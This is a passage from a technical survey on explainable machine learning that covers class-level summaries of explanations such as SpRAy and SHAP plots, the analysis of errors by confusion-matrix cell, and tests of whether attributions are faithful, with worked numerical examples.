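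The participants clearly preferred NormLIME, but they saw nothing of the network's behaviour, so their preference is evidence that its explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to the network.

In a second experiment, Ahern and colleagues compared the methods by the network's error instead of by opinions. They ranked the features by each method, removed the lowest-ranked ones, retrained the network and measured how much the error rose. Removing half the pixels did not increase the error with either NormLIME's or SHAP's ranking, but SHAP and LIME both did better than NormLIME once 60% or more of the pixels were removed. NormLIME had a larger advantage when the features were the outputs of the network's second convolutional layer instead of pixels. Removing the 30% it ranked lowest raised accuracy from 99.06% to 99.31%. Removing 80% did not reduce accuracy with NormLIME's ranking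 but reduced it by 0.3 percentage points with LIME's.

Retraining limits what these results show about the original network. Ahern and colleagues retrained because they wanted to know which features are useful for the task, not how much one trained model relies on them. In the example with two matching income records, model A uses only the application form. A ranking that wrongly put the form last would still pass this test, because a retrained model could use the bank's record instead.

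### Four ways to recognise a horse

Averaging assumes that one description fits the whole class. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) instead looked for groups of inputs that a model classifies for different reasons. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions.

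They studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches in eight regions of the image and passes the result to a linear model. The two were about equally good at finding horses, with an average precision (a score that combines precision at different levels of recall) of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

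The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the model's output among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards, giving each unit $i$ a relevance of

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j ,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$ in the next layer. Each unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same.

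On some horse photographs, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a line of text crediting the website the picture came from. About a fifth of the horse images had such a source tag, and nobody had noticed in years of using the collection as a benchmark.

Looking at heatmaps one by one had already revealed the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to find such patterns without reading every heatmap. The procedure, applied to one class at a time, is as follows:

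1. Compute a heatmap for each image of the class and shrink it to a grid of 20 by 20 cells.
2. Link each heatmap to the few that resemble it most.
3. Write the links as a matrix $W$, with a 1 for each linked pair, and compute $L = D - W$, where $D$ holds the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of $L$ and look for a sudden jump from one to the next.
5. Sort the heatmaps into as many clusters as there are eigenvalues before the jump, and have a person look at each cluster.

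The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. If four heatmaps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second zero indicates two groups. Linking a heatmap in one pair to a heatmap in the other changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so an analyst looks for several small eigenvalues followed by a jump. SpRAy uses a rescaled version of $L$ that allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

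For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. In the four clusters, the classifier responded respectively to a horse and rider, to hurdles and other riding equipment, to the tag in upright photographs, and to the tag in wide ones. The neural network's heatmaps formed a single group. The photographs themselves also formed a single group, so clustering them would not have revealed the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on the tag.

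### Adding and removing the tag

A cluster of similar heatmaps suggests a hypothesis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues tested by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They also put a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse only after they added the tag. These are a few chosen examples, but across the test set the Fisher vector classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged images than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

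SpRAy's more original discovery was a cluster of aeroplane images whose heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and seen nothing wrong with the neural network. The network needed square inputs, so the software had filled the extra space by repeating each photograph's edge pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands.

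They tested this one on every image in the class. Filling the space with random noise lowered the network's "aeroplane" output most, while sky blue lowered it much less. Adding plain sky-coloured bands to photographs of other things raised the output. The effect was stronger for about 3,800 wide photographs, which need bands at the top and bottom, than for about 900 upright ones, which need them at the sides. Despite this bias, the network still relied mostly on the aeroplanes themselves. In *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues later extended the search to larger collections, including ImageNet and a set of skin lesion photographs, and proposed ways to suppress the artefacts they found.

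### SHAP summary plots

With tabular data, a feature such as blood pressure means the same thing for every input, so an analyst can plot all its contributions instead of averaging them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced SHAP summary plots, which do this. The usual version, called a beeswarm plot, has a row for each feature and a dot for each input. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low. Dots pile up where many inputs have similar SHAP values. In a plot for one class, the SHAP values are contributions to that class's output.

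The four features in the table at the start of this section would look different from one another in such a plot. A would have two piles of dots on opposite sides of zero, and B would have one pile at +0.4. C would have a large pile at zero and five dots far to the right, and D would have one pile slightly to the right of zero.

Feature C's pattern occurs in practice. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) modelled the risk of death over 20 years for 14,407 people. Many medical measurements had a low average importance but a long tail of dots on the right, because an abnormal value greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. Text classifiers can produce a similar pattern, because any one word is missing from most texts. In *Explainable detection of depression in Arabic tweets*, the most influential word had a mean absolute SHAP value of only 0.0314 over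 616 texts. In the beeswarm plot, its positive contributions came mainly from texts where the word was prominent, and its contributions in other texts were near or below zero.

A beeswarm plot still loses information. *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out that it flattens the curve relating a feature's value to its effect. For example, Lundberg and colleagues' model of kidney disease predicted a higher risk once systolic blood pressure passed about 125. That threshold is easy to see when blood pressure is plotted against its SHAP value, but not in a row of coloured dots. The rows are also separate, so a reader can't tell which dots belong to the same person. Lundberg and colleagues addressed this by clustering people by their SHAP values, which grouped those with similar risks for similar reasons.

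The best summary therefore depends on the fault. In almost every boat image, the Fisher vector classifier recognised the boat mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. An average heatmap shows this well, but clustering finds at most weakly separated groups because nearly all the heatmaps are alike. Clustering works better for a shortcut that affects a distinct minority of images, provided there are enough of them to form a group. The average horse heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner only because the tag was usually there, and it couldn't show that the tag mattered in about a fifth of the images. A beeswarm plot would show that proportion if the tag were a feature, but the only features in a photograph are its pixels.

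### Grouping by named parts and by kinds of input

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use a second model to outline and name parts of a picture, such as "mane" or "watermark". They average the heatmap within each part, then average the results for each named part across a class. They argue that SpRAy would split a watermark that appears in different corners into several clusters, as it did with the horse tag in upright and wide photographs. In their test, they put watermarks in random corners of zebra pictures and trained a classifier to tell zebras from horses. The watermark's average attribution was 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves.

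They offer two averages across images. The relative average uses only images that contain the part, as NormLIME does with features, so a rare watermark stays visible. The absolute average counts the part as zero in images where it is missing, so it gives more weight to parts that the second model finds often. They recommend showing the number of images next to the relative average. Positive and negative values can still cancel within a part, because the method takes the absolute value only after averaging over the part's pixels.

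The list of names also limits what this method can find. For three ordinary classes, Hinns and Martens used twelve parts per class, which ChatGPT suggested and they edited. Such a list would probably not have included the plain bands around the aeroplanes.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) takes up to 60 images that the model assigned to a class, whatever their true label, and breaks down the network's internal activity on them into six recurring patterns. The method doesn't need names for the patterns, but a person then has to interpret them. *Extending XReason* (2025) pools the important features of all training inputs that the model assigned to a class. If the pool is a plain set, it doesn't show how many inputs each feature was important for.

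A class may also be too broad a group to summarize. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) explains a classifier that decides whether a person or an AI wrote the messages in a conversation. It groups explanations by dialogue act, the purpose of a message, such as asking for something or giving information. It tests word rankings by deleting up to 20 of the highest-ranked words and measuring how much the prediction changes. Using a separate ranking for each dialogue act changed the prediction more than using one ranking for all messages, on every dataset and for both classes. However, smaller groups have more sampling error. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment*, which splits its SHAP summaries by sex and education, warns against drawing strong conclusions from the small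 groups.

Even a good description of a class may not distinguish it from other classes. In *An Investigation of Interpretability Techniques for Deep Learning in Predictive Process Analytics*, Moreira, Sindhgatta and colleagues (2020) made LIME summaries for several types of cancer, using a classifier with about 57% accuracy. The summaries included the activity "Consultation", which does little to distinguish one type of cancer from another.

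### Summarising explanations that are wrong

All these summaries are computed from the explanations, so they can remove errors in the explanations only if those errors cancel out. Suppose a feature has no effect on the model, but each explanation gives it a contribution of +0.1 or −0.1 at random. Over 100 inputs the mean will be close to zero, but the mean absolute value will still be 0.1. If the explanations always give it +0.1, the mean will be 0.1 too, and adding inputs will only make this wrong value look more certain. Clustering would group heatmaps that share an error, and the group could be mistaken for a real pattern in the model's behavior.

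Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found this kind of consistent error in a test modelled on the horse tag. They trained neural networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the class. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it didn't help to predict the class. In the third, none of the photographs had it.

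The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on similar test pictures, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the second version scored about 89% on both sets.

The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including a version of SHAP for neural networks and LRP with the settings from the horse study. On watermarked pictures, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance per pixel, whichever version the network had learned from. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, compared with only 2% to 3% for whether the watermark had been informative in training. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network,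 produced similar maps.

For every kind of network, the watermark was clearly visible in the main pattern across the heatmaps of all the watermarked pictures. An analyst who read only this summary would suspect all the networks of using a shortcut, although only those trained on the first version had learned one.

The methods may not always be wrong to highlight the watermark. A network that doesn't use the watermark's meaning may still have to process those pixels to recognise the animal underneath, and networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when one appeared. Clark and colleagues also retrained the networks with the colour encoding reversed, so that dark pixels rather than bright ones had high values. Two of the five methods then gave the watermark less importance than the same area had without it. The need to process the watermark's pixels can't explain this change, because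 the pictures contained the same information and the retrained networks were about as accurate. Clark and colleagues tested only one network design and did not test LIME.

A summary computed by querying the classifier directly avoids inheriting these errors. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, did this for classifiers that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. For each feature, they measured how often changing it changed the prediction and how often copying its value to other sites produced the same prediction there, averaging over many sites. The features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest did not always score highest on these measures. An analyst can use such disagreements to decide which rankings to check, although they don't prove the rankings wrong, because the rankings measure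 something different.

The horse finding survives this criticism because it doesn't rest on heatmaps alone. A source tag has sharp edges, so it might have stood out in the heatmaps even if the classifier didn't use it. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider instead, which is some evidence against that possibility, but Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two classifiers. The edited photographs are stronger evidence, because the edits changed the classifier's predictions.

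## Explanations sorted by the cells of the confusion matrix

Class summaries such as NormLIME's usually pool correct and wrong predictions. Separating them can help an analyst find the cause of errors. For example, a feature that supports the digit "3" in 8s misclassified as 3s, but rarely in real 3s, may be causing the errors. Binary classification gives four groups to compare. True positives and true negatives are correct predictions, false positives are negatives classified as positive, and false negatives are positives classified as negative.

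### Predicting how a business process will end

Companies log the steps of processes such as insurance claims, and a classifier can use the steps so far to predict how a case will end. Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and Maggi (2020), in *Explainability in Predictive Process Monitoring*, proposed using explanations to find the features that lead such a classifier into mistakes. Their procedure was partly manual. *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023) turned it into an automatic pipeline:

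1. Train a classifier and compute a SHAP explanation for each prediction.
2. Sort the explanations into true and false positives and negatives.
3. Find the feature values that appear frequently in the explanations in each cell.
4. Pick out the values that are typical of errors and not of correct predictions.
5. Alter those values in the training data to reduce their influence.
6. Retrain the classifier and compare its performance with the original's.

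All the explanations in the paper come from SHAP. The "different explanation styles" in its subtitle are different ways of turning a case into features. The simple-index encoding has one feature for each position in the sequence, whose value is the activity at that position. The complex-index encoding adds the data recorded with each activity, such as an amount of money. The third encoding uses Declare, a language for rules about the order of activities, such as "every request for documents is eventually followed by a payment".

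The encoding affects which patterns the third step can find. Suppose 30 false positives all contain a second request for documents, at position 4 in ten of them, position 5 in ten and position 6 in ten. The simple-index encoding represents these as three different feature values, each present in only a third of the cases. A search for frequent values may therefore miss them. A Declare feature for "at least two requests for documents" has the same value in all 30.

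The study covers three synthetic and seven real datasets and measures performance by macro-F1. A class's F1 score combines its precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The peer-reviewed version, *Explain, adapt, retrain* (2026), presents the pipeline as an effective way to raise accuracy on real data. Retraining often raised macro-F1, but in some cases the score stayed the same or fell, as would be expected if some of the suspicious values were not causing the errors.

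### A value that only the false positives share

Take an invented insurer whose classifier predicts whether a claim will be settled late, with "late" as the positive class. On 1,000 labelled claims it produces 150 true positives, 50 false positives, 50 false negatives and 750 true negatives. SHAP gives these counts of explanations in which a value supports "late":

| Feature value | 150 true positives | 50 false positives |
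|---|---|---|
| Expert visit requested | 120 | 35 |
| Repair estimate missing | 90 | 40 |
| Filed by phone | 0 | 40 |

"Filed by phone" stands out because it supports 80% of the false alarms and none of the correct predictions. A missing estimate supports just as many false alarms, but it also supports most of the correct predictions, so changing it would probably do harm.

If the classifier stopped using the phone line as evidence and all 40 claims moved to "on time" with nothing else changing, precision for "late" would rise from 75% to 94% and macro-F1 from 0.84 to 0.90. Whether the claims would move depends on how much "filed by phone" contributes to each prediction. The phone line may have been understaffed in the year the training data come from, so that the classifier learned to add 0.30 to the probability of "late" for every phone claim. Without that addition, a false positive at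 0.65 would drop to 0.35 and be labelled "on time". Or callers may send their repair estimates later by post, which makes phone claims hard to judge at this stage. The classifier then predicts "late" mainly because the estimate is missing, and "filed by phone" adds only 0.05. Removing it would leave the claim at 0.60, still labelled "late". A count of supporting values would not distinguish these two cases.

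A quick first check is the attribute's base rate in the true class. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which audits classifiers of medical images, counts an attribute as an error attribute only if the error rate within a true class is much higher with it than without it. Suppose 640 of the insurer's 800 on-time claims came by phone. Then the error rate is 6.25% both for phone claims (40 of 640) and for the rest (10 of 160), and the 80% share of errors that came by phone simply matches the phone share of all on-time claims. If only 100 came by phone, the rates are 40% and 1.4%. Errors are then concentrated among phone claims, but the rates don't show why.

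To find out why, the insurer can change only "phone" to "online" in the 40 false positives and run the classifier again. If most of the labels change, the value was producing the errors. If hardly any do, it was only occurring in claims that were difficult for other reasons. The insurer can also make the reverse edit, putting "phone" into correctly classified online claims and counting how many become false positives.

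*TRUE* (2026) makes both kinds of edit in a study of errors in language models' reasoning. It adds a suspected cause of failure to problems the model solved, removes it from problems the model got wrong, and recomputes the correct answers where the edit changes them. It also measures how far the ranking of suspected causes depends on the number of examples, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On problems about short computer programs, τ was between 0.00 and 0.18 with five examples and between 0.33 and 0.47 with about ten. The paper calls the method reliable with 10 to 20 examples, which seems optimistic for these problems. An error cell with a dozen cases may be too small to give a reliable ranking.

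### When the errors are just hard cases

A value that passes the editing test is not necessarily a fault. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Ovarian Cancer*, Ucuzal and Kıvrak (2025) trained classifiers on blood tests and other routine data from 309 patients with ovarian masses, 140 of them malignant. They used SHAP to examine 27 cancers that the model had missed. In about 70% of these, the tumour markers were below the usual risk thresholds.

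Raising the markers in those records would probably change many of the predictions to "malignant", so in that sense the low values caused the errors. But low markers are good evidence that a mass is benign, and a classifier trained to ignore them would presumably do worse overall. These patients need another test more than a retrained model, because the markers did not reveal their cancers.

The analyst therefore has to combine the editing test with retraining, the last step of the process-prediction pipeline, and compare results on fresh cases not used in training or in finding the pattern. The test also needs a control in which the analyst alters another, equally common value, because changing the training data can affect a model's performance for reasons unrelated to the suspected feature. If altering "filed by phone" removes false positives and altering the control value doesn't, the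 insurer has good grounds to conclude that "filed by phone" was causing them.

Several recent studies stop before this point. *An Optimized and Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Prediction* (August 2026) compares SHAP explanations from all four cells. Its false positives had blood sugar readings close to the diagnostic threshold along with risk factors such as high blood pressure, and its false negatives had similar readings with little contribution from other risk factors. Both groups are borderline patients, who are hard for any classifier to get right, so the comparison gives a developer little to fix.

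*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on a detector of harmful content, explains true positives, false positives and false negatives chosen from the model's confident predictions. This keeps out borderline cases, but a few chosen examples can't show how common a pattern is. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) has the same limit. It examined phishing messages that a language model had classified as legitimate, many of them laid out like professional newsletters, and concluded from SHAP that the model was using a simple and brittle rule. The analysis was manual, and the paper suggests that a system could combine SHAP values from thousands of failures. Such a system would also have to include correctly accepted newsletters. The model may rely on a professional layout there too, in which case the rule's help in accepting legitimate messages has to be weighed against the missed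 attacks.

In *SpeechDETECT*, Zolnoori, Esmaeili and colleagues (2026) make this kind of comparison systematically for a classifier that detects cognitive impairment from recorded speech. They test whether the most influential features differ between each error cell (false positives and false negatives) and each correct cell (true positives and true negatives). Comparing false negatives with true negatives is more useful for finding bad evidence, because the classifier gave both groups the same label. Comparing them with true positives shows how the missed patients differ from those the classifier detected. The smaller of the two test sets has only 71 people, so its error cells can't be large.

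### GRAPHIC: studying the confusions themselves

In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations derived from single samples, including LIME's, may be flawed because of labelling errors or sampling bias, and that how a network learns to separate its classes often matters more than any one decision.

Wrong labels matter especially when explanations are sorted by cell. SHAP doesn't use the true label, so a wrong label doesn't change the explanation, but it does put it in the wrong cell. Suppose a classifier classifies 950 of 1,000 inputs correctly, and ten of those 950 have a wrong label in the dataset. The matrix will contain 60 errors, ten of which are correct predictions. If a better classifier makes only ten real errors, half of its 20 recorded errors will be correct predictions, and the analyst will be searching them for a fault that isn't there.

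Fröhlich and colleagues' method, GRAPHIC, builds confusion matrices for the hidden layers of a neural network as well as for its output. A hidden layer doesn't predict a class, so they train a simple linear classifier to predict one from the layer's activity $h$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{CE}(z, y) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{CE}(z, \tilde{y}),$$

where $z$ is the linear classifier's output, $y$ the true label, $\tilde{y}$ the network's own prediction and $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit a label. With $\lambda = 1$, the linear classifier learns the true labels, and its accuracy measures how well a straight boundary can separate the classes at that layer. With $\lambda = 0$, it learns to imitate the network, which is the version they use to study confusions.

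They then count how the linear classifier labels images it was not trained on, divide by the size of each true class and set the diagonal to zero, which leaves only the errors. The result is a graph in which each class is a point and an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ has as its weight $C_{ij}$, the share of class $i$ mistaken for $j$. To find groups of classes that are often confused with one another, GRAPHIC looks for the grouping with the highest modularity,

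$$Q = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i,j \text{ in same group}} \Big( C_{ij} - \frac{\text{out}_i\,\text{in}_j}{t} \Big),$$

where $\text{out}_i$ is the total weight of the arrows leaving $i$, $\text{in}_j$ the total arriving at $j$ and $t$ the total in the whole graph. The subtracted term is the weight one would expect if arrows landed at random.

Suppose a classifier has four classes and five confusions of 0.2 each, which sum to 1: man and boy in both directions, flatfish and shark in both directions, and flatfish mistaken for man. Grouping man with boy and flatfish with shark keeps 0.8 inside the groups, against an expected 0.48, so $Q = 0.32$. Moving flatfish into the group with man and boy gives $Q = -0.08$. The first grouping is therefore better, and it leaves the confusion of flatfish for man visible as an oddity between groups.

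### Flatfish, maples and children

Fröhlich and colleagues applied GRAPHIC to a convolutional network with about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. In an early layer, the graph had a strong arrow from "flatfish" to "man" and none in the other direction. The arrow reflects a real feature of the dataset, in which many of the flatfish pictures show anglers holding their catch. Researchers already knew about this problem, but an earlier graph method had missed the connection because it dropped weak confusions and used only the final layer, where the arrow is faint.

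The graph also showed that maples were mistaken for oaks more often than the reverse. In the photographs, maples tend to have red or yellow leaves and oaks green ones. Fröhlich and colleagues recoloured five pictures of each. The predicted class changed in six of the ten, and the probability of "maple" rose in the oaks that kept their label. This is decent evidence that the network uses leaf colour, though ten edited pictures can't show how many of the confusions are due to colour. The class-level graph showed which pair of classes to examine, but people had to look at the pictures to think of colour and edit individual pictures to confirm it.

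The network often confused "boy", "girl" and "baby", so 31 people labelled the same pictures. They confused these classes too, though less often than the network did, and when a picture came up a second time, they gave it a different label 17% of the time. Many of these errors may not come from any particular feature, since the pictures are small and nobody has defined the age at which a baby becomes a boy. The human study revealed this, but neither SHAP values nor the graph alone would, because the graph's confusion matrices rest on the same doubtful labels.

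GRAPHIC needs access to the network's internals and a person to interpret the graph. Analysing four layers at 15 stages of training took about seven hours on one data-centre GPU, even with early stopping for each linear classifier. The method is also of little use to the insurer, because a graph with only two classes, "late" and "on time", has two points and two arrows, which leaves nothing to group.

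### Explaining one class against another

Some recent methods use the confusion matrix to decide which explanation to compute. An ordinary attribution for "maple" may mostly highlight a trunk and branches, which count just as much towards "oak". *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) instead explains the margin, the difference between the network's raw scores for the two classes. For example, if the trunk adds 2.0 to both scores, while red leaves add 0.5 to "maple" and subtract 0.7 from "oak", the trunk contributes zero to the margin and the leaves contribute 1.2. The method automatically extracts visual patterns from the network and distinguishes those that affect both classes alike from those that favour one.

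For each class, *CASE* (2025) uses the confusion matrix from held-out data to find the rival classes that the network most often confuses with it. It then removes the component that the class's gradient shares with the average gradient of those rivals. The resulting heatmap is meant to show only what is distinctive of the class. For single mistakes, *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) alters the input so that the network classifies it correctly, then maps which regions supported the wrong class before the change and which support the right one after it.

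Other work groups the errors first. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods of this kind may misidentify the cause of a group of errors, because their descriptions are disconnected from how the model reached its predictions. They use concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "red leaves", and then compute the class from those concepts alone. They group errors that share a mispredicted concept, and that concept is an actual step in the model's computation. The classifier has to be built this way from the start, so the method can't be used on existing models of another design.

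*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) includes a check that works for ordinary classifiers. It clusters the misclassified inputs, retrains the model with 85% of one cluster and measures the change in accuracy on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. A large gain inside the cluster and a small one outside would suggest that the cluster's errors have a common cause that more examples can correct. Such a result for the insurer's phone claims would count against the idea that they are too hard to judge. Retraining should produce no such gain on pictures that people label differently from one day to the next.

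## Testing whether explanations describe the model

The insurer can test one suspicion about its classifier by changing "phone" to "online" and rerunning the claims. Testing an explanation method as a whole is harder, because nobody has a complete list of the features that a large neural network used for a prediction. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the explanation would be unnecessary if such a list existed. Researchers therefore test related properties that they can observe, and a method may do well on one test and badly on another.

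### Models simple enough to read

One solution is to test the explanation method on a model whose workings are already known. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review, calls this the white box check. Researchers train a readable model, apply the method as if they couldn't see inside the model, and compare the explanation with what the model does.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way in 2016. They trained logistic regression models and decision trees on 1,600 book reviews and, separately, on 1,600 DVD reviews, and made sure that no prediction depended on more than ten words. For each of 400 test reviews, LIME made 15,000 altered copies and returned up to ten words. They measured recall, the share of the words behind each prediction that LIME found. It averaged above 90% for both types of model and both sets of reviews.

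A simpler method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often changed nothing. The classifier that returns "space" for either "orbit" or "shuttle" causes the same problem.

Recall doesn't penalise wrong entries. If a prediction depended on four words, an explanation with those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. Recall also doesn't depend on the sizes of the weights, so it would be perfect even in Garreau and von Luxburg's example, where LIME gave two equally important features very different weights. A model that uses ten words is also far simpler than the models people most want explained.

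In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues included classifiers that are hard to interpret, such as a random forest that received each review as an average of word vectors. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing all of those features changed the classifier's label. A simulated user had to judge whether each prediction was trustworthy from the explanation alone, as in the SP-LIME experiment. LIME beat three other methods for all four types of classifier on both sets of reviews. This experiment doesn't require knowing which features the classifier actually uses, but it tests only whether the surrogate predicts the effect of one kind of deletion.

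Researchers can also train a complex model on data in which only certain features predict the label. The 2022 review recommends checking the model's accuracy, because explanations can't be judged against the intended rule if the model hasn't learned it. In a similar kind of test, researchers have planted known faults in X-ray classifiers.

### How closely the surrogate fits

For methods like LIME, a more direct check is to compare the surrogate's outputs with the classifier's on inputs near the one being explained. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use the formula

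$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \big(f(z_j) - g(z_j)\big)^2}{\sum_j \big(f(z_j) - \bar f\,\big)^2},$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $g$ the surrogate, $z_j$ the nearby inputs and $\bar f$ the classifier's average output on them. The score is negative if the surrogate does worse than always returning that average.

For LIME's equal-weight surrogate of the three-word newsgroup classifier, the squared errors on the eight copies add up to 0.005 and the denominator of $R^2$ is 0.675, so $R^2$ is about 0.993. The surrogate from the very narrow kernel scores 0.970 on the same eight copies. It would score 1 on the four copies that lack at most one word, so which surrogate looks better depends on the test points.

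$R^2$ can also be low when the surrogate's predictions are very close to the classifier's. Suppose the classifier returns 0.998 on half of the nearby inputs and 1.000 on the other half. A surrogate that always returns 0.999 is off by only 0.001 on each input, but its $R^2$ is 0.

A more serious problem is that a surrogate can fit the model perfectly while using the wrong feature. Model A in the income example uses only the application form. If the form and bank entries match in all the nearby inputs, a surrogate that uses only the bank's entry has an $R^2$ of 1. The error would show only on inputs where the two entries differ.

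Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also measure regularity, the similarity between an input's explanation and those of its nearest neighbours in the data. A method that returned the same list of weights for every input would be perfectly regular and stable, so regularity and stability alone do not show that explanations are faithful.

### Deleting the highest-ranked features

Deletion tests work for any method that ranks features. The tester removes the highest-ranked feature, then the next, and records the classifier's output each time. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly.

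The newsgroup classifier gives the post with "Posting", "Host" and "God" a probability of 0.8 for "Atheism". Here is what happens with three different rankings:

| Words removed | "Posting", "Host", "God" | "Host", "Posting", "God" | "God", "Host", "Posting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| First | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| First two | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| All three | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.27** | **0.40** | **0.70** |

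The area for each column is the average height of the line through its four values, so a smaller area means a faster fall. By this measure, the ranking that starts with "Posting" is the best of the three.

The opposite test, insertion, starts from an empty post and puts the words back. With "Posting" first, the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, which gives an area of 0.70. A larger area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.43 here.

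Sarpong and Commey describe two measures that use a fixed number of features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features. For "Posting" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. For "Host" alone, the scores are 0.2 and 0.5. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

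They also list completeness, a measure that doesn't require deleting anything. Exact SHAP values always satisfy it, even for the regression tree of Létoffé and colleagues, where the values are misleading.

### Inputs that no model has seen

Deletion has a problem that the table doesn't show. Suppose "Posting" and "Host" always come from the same header line, so that every training post contains both or neither. Removing only "Posting" then creates a post unlike any the classifier learned from. Compare these two classifiers:

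$$f_1 = 0.2 + 0.5P + 0.1H + 0.1PH - 0.1G, \qquad f_2 = 0.2 + 0.1P + 0.5H + 0.1PH - 0.1G .$$

The formulas $f_1$ and $f_2$ give the same probability to every post that has both header words or neither, as all real posts do. But deleting "Posting" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 for $f_1$ and only to 0.6 for $f_2$. The test correctly detects a difference between the formulas, though that difference may be an accident of training that never affects a real post.

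When part of a photograph is replaced, the replacement can itself influence the prediction. Suppose a grey square over empty sky lowers the probability of "aeroplane" from 0.9 to 0.5. The test counts the drop of 0.4 as the sky's contribution, but the sharp-edged grey square may have caused it, since the training images contained no such squares.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be using ResNet-50, an image network that correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed, and the original network failed mainly because the altered photographs differed from those it was trained on.

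Scores also depend on the value that replaces deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which changing this value changed the ranking of six attribution methods. Choosing a baseline for SHAP is a similar problem, but here the choice affects the score and not only the explanation. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* addresses this by testing two kinds of replacement.

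The test also favours methods that work by deletion. Value Zeroing, for example, scores a feature by setting it to zero and recording how the prediction changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing should in theory get the best possible score on a deletion test that measures the change in probability. A method that defines importance differently may score lower even if it describes the model correctly.

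### Four methods that use gradients

The next two tests mostly concern methods that need access to a neural network's internals. The simplest is the gradient map. If $S(x)$ is the network's score for a class, the map is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which gives, for each pixel, how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. For the linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is simply $(w_1, w_2)$.

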